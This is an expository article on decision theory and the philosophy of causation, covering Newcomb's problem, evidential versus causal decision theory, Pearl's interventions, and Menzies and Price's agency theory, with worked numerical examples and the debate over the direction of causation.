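# Agency Theories of Causation and Causal Decision Theory: Conditioning on Acts or Intervening on Them

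## Newcomb's problem, and conditioning versus intervening

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will follow from her choice. The usual approach is to calculate the expected utility of each act open to her, which is the average of how much she values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. These probabilities often vary with the act, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over what kind of variation should count. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so it rates an act highly when learning that she will perform it would be good news. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about.

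CDT therefore uses causation to explain which choices are rational. Agency theories explain causation in terms of choice, holding that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Anyone drawn to both views has to ask whether the two explanations support each other or are circular. This section starts with Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that led to the split between EDT and CDT.

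### Two boxes and two calculations

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party and published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) casts Satan as the predictor and supposes that his predictions are correct about 99% of the time. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

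| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists call the columns "states": conditions of the world which, together with an act, fix the outcome. Write u(A,S) for the value to the agent of doing A in state S, which here is just the sum in dollars. Write P(S|A) for the conditional probability of S given A, that is, the probability that A and S both hold divided by the probability that A holds. EDT then ranks acts by the sum, over all the states, of

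V(A) = Σ P(S|A) u(A,S).

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and she would do so even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability p, she expects $1,000,000p from taking one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p from taking both, so she prefers one box whenever p is greater than 0.5005.

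Now the other calculation. The predictor acted before the agent chose, and nothing she does at this point alters what is in the box. Where an act has no effect on the states, CDT ranks it by

U(A) = Σ P(S) u(A,S),

with the plain probability of each state in place of the probability conditional on the act. Let α be the agent's probability that the opaque box is empty. Then

U(one box) = (1 − α) × $1,000,000

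U(both boxes) = α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000 = U(one box) + $1,000.

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever α is. The agent can see this without a view about the predictor, because the lower row of the table has the higher payoff in each column. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one.

The proviso that the act has no effect on the states is essential. A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases it is more fun not to have studied, and that she should therefore not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates her mistake with numbers. She is 90% likely to pass if she studies and 20% likely if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8)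 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT and CDT agree that she should study, since studying is evidence that she will pass because it helps cause her to pass. To cover such cases in general, causal decision theorists need either a causal kind of probability or a more careful choice of states. David Lewis, for example, used states he called dependency hypotheses, which specify how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does.

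The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains their distinction as one between an act's value as news and its efficacy in attaining goals. The two usually agree, as they do for the student, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle by looking at ordinary decisions. Paul Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle it.

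People who take one box point out that almost everyone who has done so has left with $1 million, while almost everyone who took both has left with $1,000. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Reuben Stern sympathizes with CDT but thinks its defenders need to explain their position, because it sounds like a truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off, and nobody disputes that the agent should expect to be better off if she takes one box.

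Two-boxers have an equally simple argument. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay the agent more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without having such a friend. On their view, the one-boxers who became millionaires were lucky in what the predictor set before them. Their choice did not make them rich, just as buying an expensive ticket does not make business-class passengers rich, even though they are richer on average than economy passengers. Lewis, a two-boxer, did not expect this reply to convert anyone. He called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", a remark Price quotes before offering a way out.

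### A gene for smoking and cancer

Philosophers use the phrase "a Newcomb problem" for any decision in which an act is evidence for a state that it is assumed not to cause. Newcomb's original case, with the predictor and the boxes, is one example. Another involves two prisoners who think alike. Each can confess or stay silent, and neither can influence the other. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but each prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too. In medical Newcomb problems, the act is evidence for a bad outcome because a common cause, such as a gene, produces both.

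The standard medical case dates from the 1950s, when the high cancer rates of smokers became widely known. Tobacco companies claimed that smoking was harmless and that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. They were wrong about smoking, but the structure they described is still the easiest way to see how an act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. The following numbers are invented.

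Suppose that 30% of people carry the gene. Among carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Carriers have a 50% chance of cancer and non-carriers a 5% chance, whether or not they smoke. A causal graph of these variables has one arrow from the gene to smoking, one from the gene to cancer, and no others. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, meaning that its influence does not pass through any other variable in the graph. A missing arrow means that there is no direct influence, so the graph has no arrow from smoking to cancer because smoking does not affect the risk.

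In a population of 1,000 the numbers come out like this.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (300) | 240 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Non-carriers (700) | 140 | 7 | 560 | 28 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 380 | 127 | 620 | 58 |

Someone now learns that a person from this population smokes. To condition on that fact is to revise every other probability in its light, including the probabilities of its causes. The gene comes first:

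P(gene|smoke) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632.

The chance of cancer follows from it:

P(cancer|smoke) ≈ 0.632 × 0.5 + 0.368 × 0.05 ≈ 0.334.

For a non-smoker the same two steps give

P(gene|not smoke) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.097

P(cancer|not smoke) ≈ 0.097 × 0.5 + 0.903 × 0.05 ≈ 0.094.

The table shows the same thing in counts, with cancer in 127 of 380 smokers and 58 of 620 non-smokers. Smokers get cancer about three and a half times as often as non-smokers, even though smoking is harmless in this example. The gene accounts for all of the difference. Among carriers, half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers get cancer, so once a person's genetic test result is known, smoking gives no further evidence about cancer. The gene is said to "screen off" smoking from cancer.

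### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Now suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 people from this population to decide whether that person smokes, and everyone complies. Smoking then carries no information about the gene, because the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's genes. About 30% of both smokers and non-smokers will be carriers.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this idea a general form in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). Each variable in his graphs has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into that variable from the graph but keeps the arrows out of it. Pearl wrote the intervention as set(x) in 1995, but the standard notation is now do(x).

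So to find P(cancer|do(smoke)), remove the arrow from the gene to smoking and recompute. The gene keeps its original probability of 0.3, since smoking no longer tells us anything about it:

P(cancer|do(smoke)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185.

The calculation for do(not smoke) is the same and also gives 0.185, so intervening on smoking does not change the probability of cancer. This is the correct result, because smoking is harmless in this example. Intervening does preserve any correlation that comes from smoking causing cancer. If smoking added ten percentage points to everyone's risk, the graph would have an arrow from smoking to cancer, and the intervention would keep that arrow. P(cancer|do(smoke)) would then rise to 0.285, while P(cancer|do(not smoke)) would remain 0.185.

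It helps to put the general formulas next to each other. With G ranging over having the gene and lacking it,

P(cancer|smoke) = Σ P(cancer|smoke, G) P(G|smoke)

P(cancer|do(smoke)) = Σ P(cancer|smoke, G) P(G).

Pearl proves that the lower formula holds whenever G is not an effect of smoking and blocks every path in the graph that runs from smoking to cancer through an arrow into smoking. The other formula differs only in weighting the gene by P(G|smoke) instead of P(G). EDT's V and CDT's U also differ only in their weights. V weights each state by its probability given the act, while U uses the state's unconditional probability when the act does not affect it.

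That carries over into advice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives utilities for someone who enjoys smoking a little and fears cancer a great deal: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer, and −10 for cancer without smoking. Using the probabilities above, V(smoke) is about −2.34 and V(not smoke) is about −0.94, so on these figures a follower of EDT gives up smoking. U(smoke) is −0.85 and U(not smoke) is −1.85, so a follower of CDT smokes. Her gain is exactly 1, the value of the pleasure, just as the gain from taking both boxes was exactly the visible $1,000.

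Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the obvious causal graph, which Wolfgang Schwarz draws in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the agent's disposition to take one box or two causes both the prediction and her choice, which together determine her winnings. Conditioning on her taking one box raises the probability of the million to 0.99, because her choice is evidence of the disposition that the predictor detected. Intervening to make her take one box leaves that probability unchanged.

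In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek concluded from parallels like this that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. They held that the disputes are about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings it about. One problem with this diagnosis is that "intervention" is a technical term, and an agent can make a real choice without intervening in Pearl's sense. Schwarz points out that if her disposition fully determines what she does, nothing from outside the graph sets her choice, and no arrow is removed.

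### Where the arrows come from

The figure of 0.185 depends on the assumption that the gene influences smoking, which is not in the table of 1,000 people. The same counts and conditional probabilities are compatible with a case in which smoking damages a stretch of DNA and the damaged DNA causes cancer. The arrow between smoking and the gene would then be reversed, though the gene would still screen off smoking from cancer. An intervention on smoking would now change the gene, so P(cancer|do(smoke)) would be 0.334 instead of 0.185, and CDT would recommend against smoking, as EDT does. Whether the two theories disagree in this case therefore depends on the direction of that arrow, which these frequencies alone do not determine.

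Objectivists and subjectivists about causation disagree about what further fact the direction of the arrow represents. An objectivist explains it without mentioning rational choice. On this view, either genes shape habits or habits damage genes, and whichever is true was already true before anyone wondered whether to smoke. A sensible agent consults these causal facts when deciding what to do. A subjectivist holds that the role of causation in rational choice is part of what causation is. For the subjectivist, to draw the arrow from smoking to the gene is to treat smoking as something an agent could use to alter the gene. Agency theorists try to make this precise with "agent probabilities", the probabilities that things have on the supposition that an act comes about freely.

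Price defends a modest subjectivism about causation, modelled on what Lewis, his main opponent on Newcomb's problem, had said about chance. Lewis wondered whether anyone but a subjectivist could understand objective chance, since part of the idea of chance is that knowing it should guide one's degrees of belief. Price wonders the same about causation, given its role in guiding choice. If he is right, CDT cannot simply take causal facts as given independently of agents, because what counts as a causal fact already depends on what an agent could do with it. The objectivist can reply that an agent can use smoking to alter a gene only if smoking does in fact alter genes, so the causal fact explains its usefulness to the agent.

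## The agency theory of causation

Anyone who explains causation through choice has to describe what an agent could achieve by acting, and that description cannot just restate the causal facts. Peter Menzies and Huw Price made the best-known attempt in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), where they called their view the agency theory of causation. The idea that causes are things people can use was already several decades old.

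### Handles and recipes

*Taking Control* (Strandin 2020), a study of theories that tie causation to manipulation, traces one of those theories' main arguments to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929, Ramsey connected the difference between cause and effect with the position of someone deciding what to do, for whom her own present act is an "ultimate contingency". She can use a cause to influence its effect, but not the reverse.

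R. G. Collingwood distinguished three senses of "cause" in work of 1938 and 1940. In the sense he associated with medicine and engineering, a cause is something people can produce or prevent as a way of producing or preventing something else. To say that mosquito bites cause malaria is to say that people can prevent malaria by preventing bites. Collingwood accepted that an event has no cause, in this sense, for a person who can control none of its conditions. He even thought that if someone claimed to have found the cause of a disease but the claim pointed to no treatment, doctors would denounce it as a sham. Strandin objects that some untreatable diseases surely have genetic causes, and later agency theorists wanted to allow for such cases.

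In *Causation and Recipes* (1955), Douglas Gasking compared causal knowledge to a recipe. A piece of iron glows once it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so their order in time cannot show which is the cause. Gasking distinguished them by what people know how to do. People have a general technique for making things hot, which is to put them on a fire, but none for making things glow. They make iron glow by heating it. Strandin turns this account into a set of logical conditions and finds them too strict. The conditions require every cause to have a general technique that produces it and every effect to lack one, so nothing could be both an effect and a cause, as a fire is when a spark starts it and it produces smoke.

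Georg Henrik von Wright held in the 1970s that causal relations exist whether or not anyone acts, but that nobody could understand them without the concept of action. He thought people can tell a causal regularity from a coincidence because they believe that they could have interfered and that things would then have gone differently. He also distinguished the result of an action, which the action logically includes, from its consequences, which alone are effects. If someone airs a room by opening a window, the open window is the result and the fresh air is a consequence.

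Von Wright accepted, however, that nerves and muscles cause the bodily movements involved in every action. Strandin regards this as a fundamental problem, because whatever causes the movement might also cause the supposed consequence. The act and its outcome would then be related like smoking and cancer in the gene example.

### Agent probability

For Menzies and Price, a cause is an effective means by which a free agent could bring about a distinct event. They explain effectiveness using a special kind of conditional probability. The agent probability of B given A is the probability the agent assigns to B on the supposition that A comes about "ab initio, as a free act of the agent concerned". *Ab initio* means "from the beginning", so A is supposed to have a new history that starts with the agent's choice.

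Write P_A(B) for this probability, and P_notA(B) for the probability of B on the supposition that the agent freely refrains from A. Then A is an effective means to B when

P_A(B) > P_notA(B).

This condition follows from the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. Take an agent whose goals turn only on B, so that she assigns a utility of 1 to B's happening and 0 to its not happening. The expected utility of A is

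EU(A) = P_A(B) × 1 + P_A(not B) × 0 = P_A(B),

and by the same reasoning EU(not A) = P_notA(B). She should therefore choose A exactly when P_A(B) exceeds P_notA(B). The choice of 1 and 0 makes no difference. If B is worth b to her and its absence is worth n, then EU(A) = n + (b − n) P_A(B), which gives the same ranking whenever b is greater than n.

The derivation requires an agent who cares only about B. A real smoker may enjoy smoking, and her pleasure affects whether she should smoke but not whether smoking causes cancer. A cause of B is therefore something it would be rational to choose if B were one's only aim. Followers of EDT and CDT can both accept this reasoning, since it does not specify which probabilities to use.

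The usual test for such a theory is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer reads low on 95% of those days and on 5% of the rest. Storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the rest, whatever the barometer reads. Then

P(storm|low reading) ≈ 0.50

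P(storm|no low reading) ≈ 0.06.

A simple probabilistic theory counts anything that makes an event more likely as a cause of it, so it would count low readings as causes of storms. If someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" with her finger, the needle's position comes from her choice and no longer indicates the pressure. The probability of a storm stays at its overall level of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, and it would be the same if she pushed the needle the other way. P_A(B) and P_notA(B) are therefore equal, so the reading is not a cause of storms on the agency theory.

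Pearl's do(x) also gives 0.16, but calculating it requires already having a causal graph. Menzies and Price wanted to derive the graph's arrows from the probabilities. They therefore needed an understanding of free action that does not depend on causal concepts, and they claimed that people acquire one from early childhood by doing things.

### Two authors, two decision theories

Menzies and Price disagreed about where agent probabilities come from. Price took them from evidential decision theory (EDT). He had already argued for this in *Agency and probabilistic causality* (Price 1991), where he defended EDT against the charge that it treats mere correlations as reasons to act. He then used the same defence to protect probabilistic theories of causation from counterexamples such as the barometer, whose readings are correlated with storms but don't cause them. If an agent who chooses freely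 has no reason to treat her act as evidence about its usual causes, the misleading correlation disappears from her point of view, and EDT needs no separate notion of cause to remove it.

Menzies preferred a decision theory that uses objective conditional chances. A chance is a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's beliefs, such as the probability that an atom will decay within an hour. The gene example shows how this could work. On the common view that past events have a chance of either 0 or 1, the chance that a smoker has the gene is fixed before she chooses, and her choice cannot change it. She does not know whether she has the gene, so she averages her chance of cancer over the two possibilities. The result is 0.185 for each option, the same as with intervening.

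Despite this disagreement, both authors required the verdicts on Newcomb problems to at least agree with those of CDT. Their definition left little alternative in the medical cases, because if the agent probability of cancer were higher given smoking, smoking would count as a cause of cancer in a story that stipulates that it is harmless. The same requirement implies that taking one box is not a means to getting the million, a verdict Price reconsiders in later work.

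### The comparison with colour

Philosophers have long called qualities such as colour and taste "secondary" because they seem to depend on observers in a way that "primary" qualities such as shape do not. On the dispositional theory of colour, an object is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. Menzies and Price widened the notion of a secondary quality to include causation, where the relevant human response is an action instead of a sensation. They then argued that the standard objections to agency theories resemble objections to the dispositional theory of colour that philosophers already know how to answer.

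One of these objections is that the theory confuses evidence for causation with the nature of causation. Experiments are an excellent way to find out what causes what, as thermometers are for finding out how hot things are, but few people would define heat by thermometers. Menzies and Price reply that people also find out that a tomato is red by looking at it. A dispositional theory of color can define redness in terms of looking without confusing evidence with nature, because it makes the observer's response part of what redness is.

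This reply shows that a theory can include human responses without making a mistake, but it leaves open whether causation is more like redness or heat. Strandin concludes that manipulation has a special role in how people acquire causal knowledge but should have no place in the definition of a cause. Both sides can use the barometer example. Pushing the needle can show that readings and storms have a common cause, and someone who thinks that cause was there all along can run the same test.

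Price takes a different approach in a later paper, *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014). He says that his co-author was more of a metaphysician than he was, and that he would rather not treat the agency theory as an account of what causation is. He presents it as "philosophical anthropology", which tries to explain why creatures in our situation came to think and speak in causal terms. This explanation cannot confuse evidence with the nature of causation, because it makes no claim about what causation is. Price expects readers who wanted such a claim to complain that he has changed the subject.

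The comparison between causation and colour has another weakness, separate from the objection. A tomato looks red because of something about its surface, and physicists can describe the light it reflects without using colour words. Menzies and Price similarly claim that when one event is a means to another, this is because of intrinsic features of the situation that are not themselves causal. But they have no comparable description of those features, and they need one most in situations where nobody can act.

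### Earthquakes

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, although nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price considered saying that if an agent could move the plates, she could bring about earthquakes. They rejected this because dispositions do not always manifest when tested. The test may remove the disposition, or something else may prevent it from manifesting. For example, an agent powerful enough to push a continent might disturb the conditions under which friction produces earthquakes.

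Menzies and Price appealed to resemblance to explain how people can recognize causes that no one can manipulate, such as the plate movements that cause earthquakes. Seismologists build artificial simulations of moving plates, in which they can produce one event by means of another. If the real plates resemble the simulation in their intrinsic, non-causal features, people can infer that the real events are causally related too.

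James Woodward, whose book *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops a theory of causation in terms of interventions, objects that small models are often misleading, because processes that make no difference on a laboratory bench can matter a great deal at the scale of a continent. A model resembles the real plates in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both, but then the theory uses causation to explain causation. Woodward does not think that the rejected conditional would do better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he considers the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone agents. It is hard to see what situation to imagine when asking what people could have brought about there.

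Price answers that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone assumes that there are causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene, so Woodward too must extend causal claims from places where people can act to places where they cannot. If he does this by relying on non-causal similarities, he concedes that they exist. If he relies on something else, such as the assumption that moving an experiment elsewhere makes no difference, Menzies and Price can rely on it as well.

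That is a fair answer to the objection that an agency theory cannot cover earthquakes at all, but it does not save the 1993 theory as Menzies and Price conceived it. They set out to define causation in non-causal terms, so any causal assumption in their account of what resembles what would defeat the purpose. Woodward can allow such assumptions because he never attempted a non-causal definition. Price can now be more relaxed about them because he no longer aims to reduce causation to something else.

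### Causes without agents

Even if causes are means for agents, lightning could cause forest fires before anyone existed who could make use of it, just as sunsets were red before any animal had eyes. In both cases, people apply the standards they actually have when they describe times at which nobody had any. For the same reason, the theory need not imply that different agents would have lived among different causes.

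Menzies and Price thought that causation depended on human nature even less than colour does. Creatures with different eyes might sort surfaces into different colours, but agents much stronger or weaker than human beings would still recognise the same causal relations, as long as they reasoned by analogy from what they could do to what they could not. Only beings that could not act at all, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, would lack the concept of causation.

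Price now thinks this was a mistake. He imagines agents in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic "arrow" of time points the other way, so that their past lies in what we call the future. They would disagree with us about which of two events was the cause, and in his view neither side would be wrong. He compares "cause" to "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border use for those on the other side. Foreigners are real, and a traveller can be wrong about who is one, but nobody is a foreigner from every point of view. Beings without tribes or nations would have no use for the word, just as the trees would have no use for "cause".

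Woodward finds this kind of view implausibly subjective. He agrees that people formed the notion of causation because they could manipulate things, but he holds that the relations they discovered would exist even if nobody could exploit them, or if nobody existed. He argues that denying this would credit human beings with "god-like powers" to create a connection between events by taking an interest in it. He also asks why evolution would have produced creatures that distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations, since projecting that distinction onto the world seems wasteful to him.

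Price accepts that causal relations would outlast us, just as he can accept that sunsets would still be red. He answers the question about evolution by comparing causal concepts to words such as "here" and "now". A traveller cannot use a map until she knows where on it she is, even though the map itself does not need a "here". He thinks causal concepts are useful to agents for a similar reason. A deliberating agent treats some matters as open to her choice and others as fixed, including whatever she could find out before choosing. Agents who draw this line differently will disagree about which things one could change by changing others. Price sees no neutral standpoint from which to say that one of them is right.

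Price also borrows a case from Woodward. A patient dies because he has no antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have saved him by bringing some, but people do not hold the stranger causally responsible, because they do not regard such a visit as a serious possibility. Woodward admits that this brings a small element of subjectivity into causal judgements. But the case gives Price's larger claim little support. Strandin points out that many philosophers, including Lewis, already accept that practical interests affect which of an event's many causes people single out. An objectivist can say that the stranger's absence was one cause among thousands and that nobody had reason to mention it.

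The reversed agents are harder for the objectivist to explain away, because they disagree with us about which event is the cause. Price adds a case in which two wormholes lead to the same distant region, and clocks that arrive through one run in the opposite direction to those that arrive through the other. What an agent could manipulate there would depend on which wormhole she came through. The objectivist must either find something in the region's physics that determines which way causation runs, or say that there is a fact about its direction that nobody could discover. Price thinks this threat of scepticism makes his more modest view preferable.

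### Free acts that mislead

Price concedes more to another of Woodward's criticisms, which is that free acts do not always break misleading correlations, as the theory needs them to. Suppose the person with her finger on the barometer needle first looks up the air pressure and then chooses to set the needle to match. Nobody forces her, so her act is free in any ordinary sense. The reading is still correlated with storms, even though it does not cause them.

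The theory could also require that the act not be correlated with any other cause of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some passages in Price's 1991 paper suggest roughly this condition, but replies that it has little to do with freedom. Suppose also that a doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover more often than untreated patients because receiving treatment reassures them. Swallowing the drug is still correlated with recovery when the doctor freely brings it about, so even with this condition the theory wrongly counts the drug as a cause.

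In the placebo case, a doctor who cares only about recovery is right to give the drug if she has nothing better, since giving it helps. The mistake is to attribute the benefit to the substance itself. Whether the benefit comes from the substance or from being given it may not matter to an agent with a single aim and no other options, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the drug would still help if she put it in the water supply without telling anybody.

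Woodward concludes that a theory of this type needs interventions instead of free acts. An intervention on A must change A in a way that any change in B comes only through A. The doctor's act fails this test because it also affects recovery through reassurance. Some human actions are interventions and some are not, and natural events that involve no agent can also be interventions. However, the definition uses the notion of one thing affecting another, so it cannot be used to reduce causation to something non-causal.

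Price says that Woodward is "entirely right" here, and again uses colour as an analogy. Wilfrid Sellars described John, who works in a tie shop and learns that unusual lighting can make a tie look a colour it is not. John still takes what he sees as a starting point, but corrects it when the lighting is unusual. People could treat free acts in the same way, presuming that whatever regularly follows an act is an effect of what they did, and withdrawing the presumption when they discover a placebo.

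Woodward has proposed something similar as a hypothesis about human psychology. Someone who flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a light go on and off will conclude that the switch controls the light, and will usually be right. She doesn't need a definition of an intervention to do this. The habit misleads people in cases such as a badly run trial, where the experimenter unconsciously gives the drug to the healthier patients.

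He also describes how an agent could get from such habits to a fully general notion of cause. She might at first grasp only what follows from her own acts, and would then need to recognise that the same relation can hold when other people act, and later that it can hold in nature when nobody does. Price agrees that a complete defence of the agency theory would have to explain these steps. He and Woodward still differ over the order of explanation. Woodward starts from interventions and treats human acts as imperfect examples of them, while Price starts from the practice of acting and regards interventions as what agents arrive at by correcting that practice.

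### Which stone broke the bottle

The theory has a further difficulty with claims about particular events. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy throws harder, so her stone shatters the bottle and Billy's passes through the empty space a moment later. Anyone watching would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Yet her throw did not make the breaking any more probable, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle without it.

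An agency theorist might reply that causal claims depend on kinds of event. Throwing a stone at a bottle is generally an effective means of breaking it, and Suzy's throw was an event of that kind. But Billy's was too, so the theory would count both throws as causes. Describing Suzy's throw more narrowly, as one that makes its stone hit the bottle, would help, but that description already contains a causal claim.

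A more promising reply divides the story into steps. Throwing a stone is a means of getting it to touch the bottle, and touching the bottle with a fast-moving stone is a means of breaking the bottle. Only Suzy's stone touched the bottle, so this reply correctly counts only her throw as a cause of the breaking. But it assumes that a cause of a cause is always a cause, which many philosophers doubt.

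The agency theory does not help with causes that make their effects less likely. Suppose a golfer's ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it off course, but the slope happens to curve it back and it drops in. The kick was a cause of the hole-in-one, but nobody who wanted a hole-in-one would arrange for a squirrel to kick the ball. If we describe the angle of the kick and the slope of the green in enough detail, the kick might have raised the probability of a hole-in-one. But the agency theorist would then need a rule for how much detail to include, and that rule could not rely on knowing what caused what.

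Rival theories have also struggled with such cases, and Price cannot avoid them by describing how people talk instead of what causation is, because people do talk about which stone broke the bottle. The cases are less of a problem for the link between causation and choice. If Suzy wants only for the bottle to break, and she knows that Billy is about to throw, she has no reason to throw as well, and the agent probabilities imply the same. But those probabilities leave out the sense in which her stone, if she does throw it, is the one that breaks the bottle.

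## How deliberation could explain the direction of causation

Suzy threw her stone before the bottle broke, and in ordinary life causes come before their effects. Explaining why is surprisingly hard. Correlation has no direction, because if a storm is more likely given a low barometer reading, then a low reading is more likely given a storm. In symbols, P(B|A) > P(B) exactly when P(A|B) > P(A), since both mean that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

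The basic laws of physics do not supply a direction either. Given the positions and velocities of some frictionless billiard balls at one moment, Newton's laws determine both where the balls were earlier and where they will be later. This symmetry has exceptions, such as the decay of particles called neutral K-mesons, but Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, considers them too rare to explain why ordinary causes precede their effects.

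David Hume defined a cause as the earlier of two suitably related events. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake object that this rules out backward causation by a choice of words. It also doesn't explain why it makes no sense to try to influence the past. Suppose someone holds a ticket for yesterday's lottery and has not yet heard the result. It would be absurd for her to do something today to make it more likely that her number came up. Hume's definition implies only that yesterday's draw would not count as an "effect" of what she does. But if some act today would guarantee that she had won, she would not care whether the win was called an effect.

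Price and Weslake conclude that an account of causal direction should also explain why people act for the sake of later events and not earlier ones. They call this the Practical Relevance Constraint. It counts against treating causal direction as an extra fact beyond physics. If causal direction were such a fact, every cause and effect could have been swapped while the physics stayed the same. Nobody could detect the difference, and it would not matter to any decision. That leaves two possible sources for the direction of causation, either a physical asymmetry, such as the growth of disorder, or the position of someone deciding what to do.

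### Deciding and finding out

An agent who thinks that pressing a switch will light the room believes that either she will not press it or the room will light up, without already believing either half. People hold many beliefs of this form when the outcome comes after the act, and hardly any when it comes before. Price and Weslake want to explain this difference without using the notion of cause, so that they can use the difference to explain causal direction.

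Evidence in general has no such bias towards the future. If someone finds a medallion in the sand, its inscription might show that a sea captain died on that beach centuries ago. But a person who engraves the medallion herself learns nothing about the captain. When she thinks of the inscription as something she will decide to make, she takes its recent history to be her own deliberation, and an inscription with that history is no longer a sign of older events. Her deliberation does not disrupt what the inscription indicates about the future, because the deliberation comes before the act.

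Price generalizes the argument by distinguishing what a deliberator treats as open from what she treats as fixed. The open matters are those she controls directly, such as whether to move her hand, and the ends she can achieve through them. She must treat as fixed anything she could find out before choosing, because she cannot coherently treat the same matter both as information for her decision and as something the decision will settle. What she can find out before choosing is largely in the past. Later events can remain open, and her act can be evidence about them. From her point of view, then, her acts make a difference only to what comes later. If causes are means that such an agent could use, they will come before their effects.

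Price's *The practical arrow* discusses a past event that an agent may have no way of finding out about. A woman in Berlin is choosing a doughnut, and people who grew up there tend to prefer one kind. An admirer who hopes she is a native Berliner can reasonably hope that she picks that kind. But it would make no sense for her to pick it in order to have had a Berlin childhood, even if she has forgotten where she grew up, because choosing for that reason would break the usual link between the doughnut and the childhood.

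Price and Weslake allow that acts can sometimes be evidence about the past. In a story they adapt, a traveller at Aleppo airport knows that she will meet Death at noon, either there or in Damascus. Death refuses to fly, so he is already on the road to one city or the other. She can believe that either she will stay in Aleppo or he is already heading for Damascus, as long as she cannot find out which way he is going and then go to the other city (the idea behind the "bilking" argument against backward causation). Price and Weslake count this as an advantage, because they want backward causation to be unusual but conceivable.

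The argument then extends from deliberation to the rest of nature. When people ask what would have happened without an earthquake, they hold fixed what happened before it, as they would if they were deciding whether it should happen. Price and Weslake suggest that this habit is a "useful piece of folk physics" that our ancestors acquired along with the ability to deliberate. They admit that they have not shown how causal concepts grew out of it.

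The argument matters for Newcomb problems because it starts from evidence alone. If acts were often evidence about the past for the person deciding, everyday life would be full of Newcomb problems. Since it isn't, even a two-boxer has to explain why acts are mainly evidence about the future for the person deciding. Price and Weslake think this explanation may leave nothing for a separate causal asymmetry to explain.

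### Tamsin's umbrella

Fernandes gives deliberation a similar role but makes a stronger claim about causation. On her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence for B. Deliberation is proper only if the agent's evidence leaves open both what she will decide and whether B obtains.

Her main example is Tamsin, who usually takes an umbrella on mornings when there were storm clouds earlier. Her flatmate Tod has noticed this and uses her choice to predict the weather. One morning he is in a hurry, finds her hesitating, and explains why he wants to know what she will do. Tamsin says she will leave the umbrella behind because she doesn't want rain.

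Tamsin's choices normally indicate the weather because she has looked at the sky or heard a forecast. If she has done so today, her evidence already settles whether there were clouds, and she can't properly deliberate with the aim of the sky having been clear. If she has no such evidence, her choice would match the weather only by luck. Either way, leaving her umbrella at home does not cause a clear sky on this account. Deciding to take it can still be good evidence that she will stay dry, because that connection does not depend on anything she learned before choosing.

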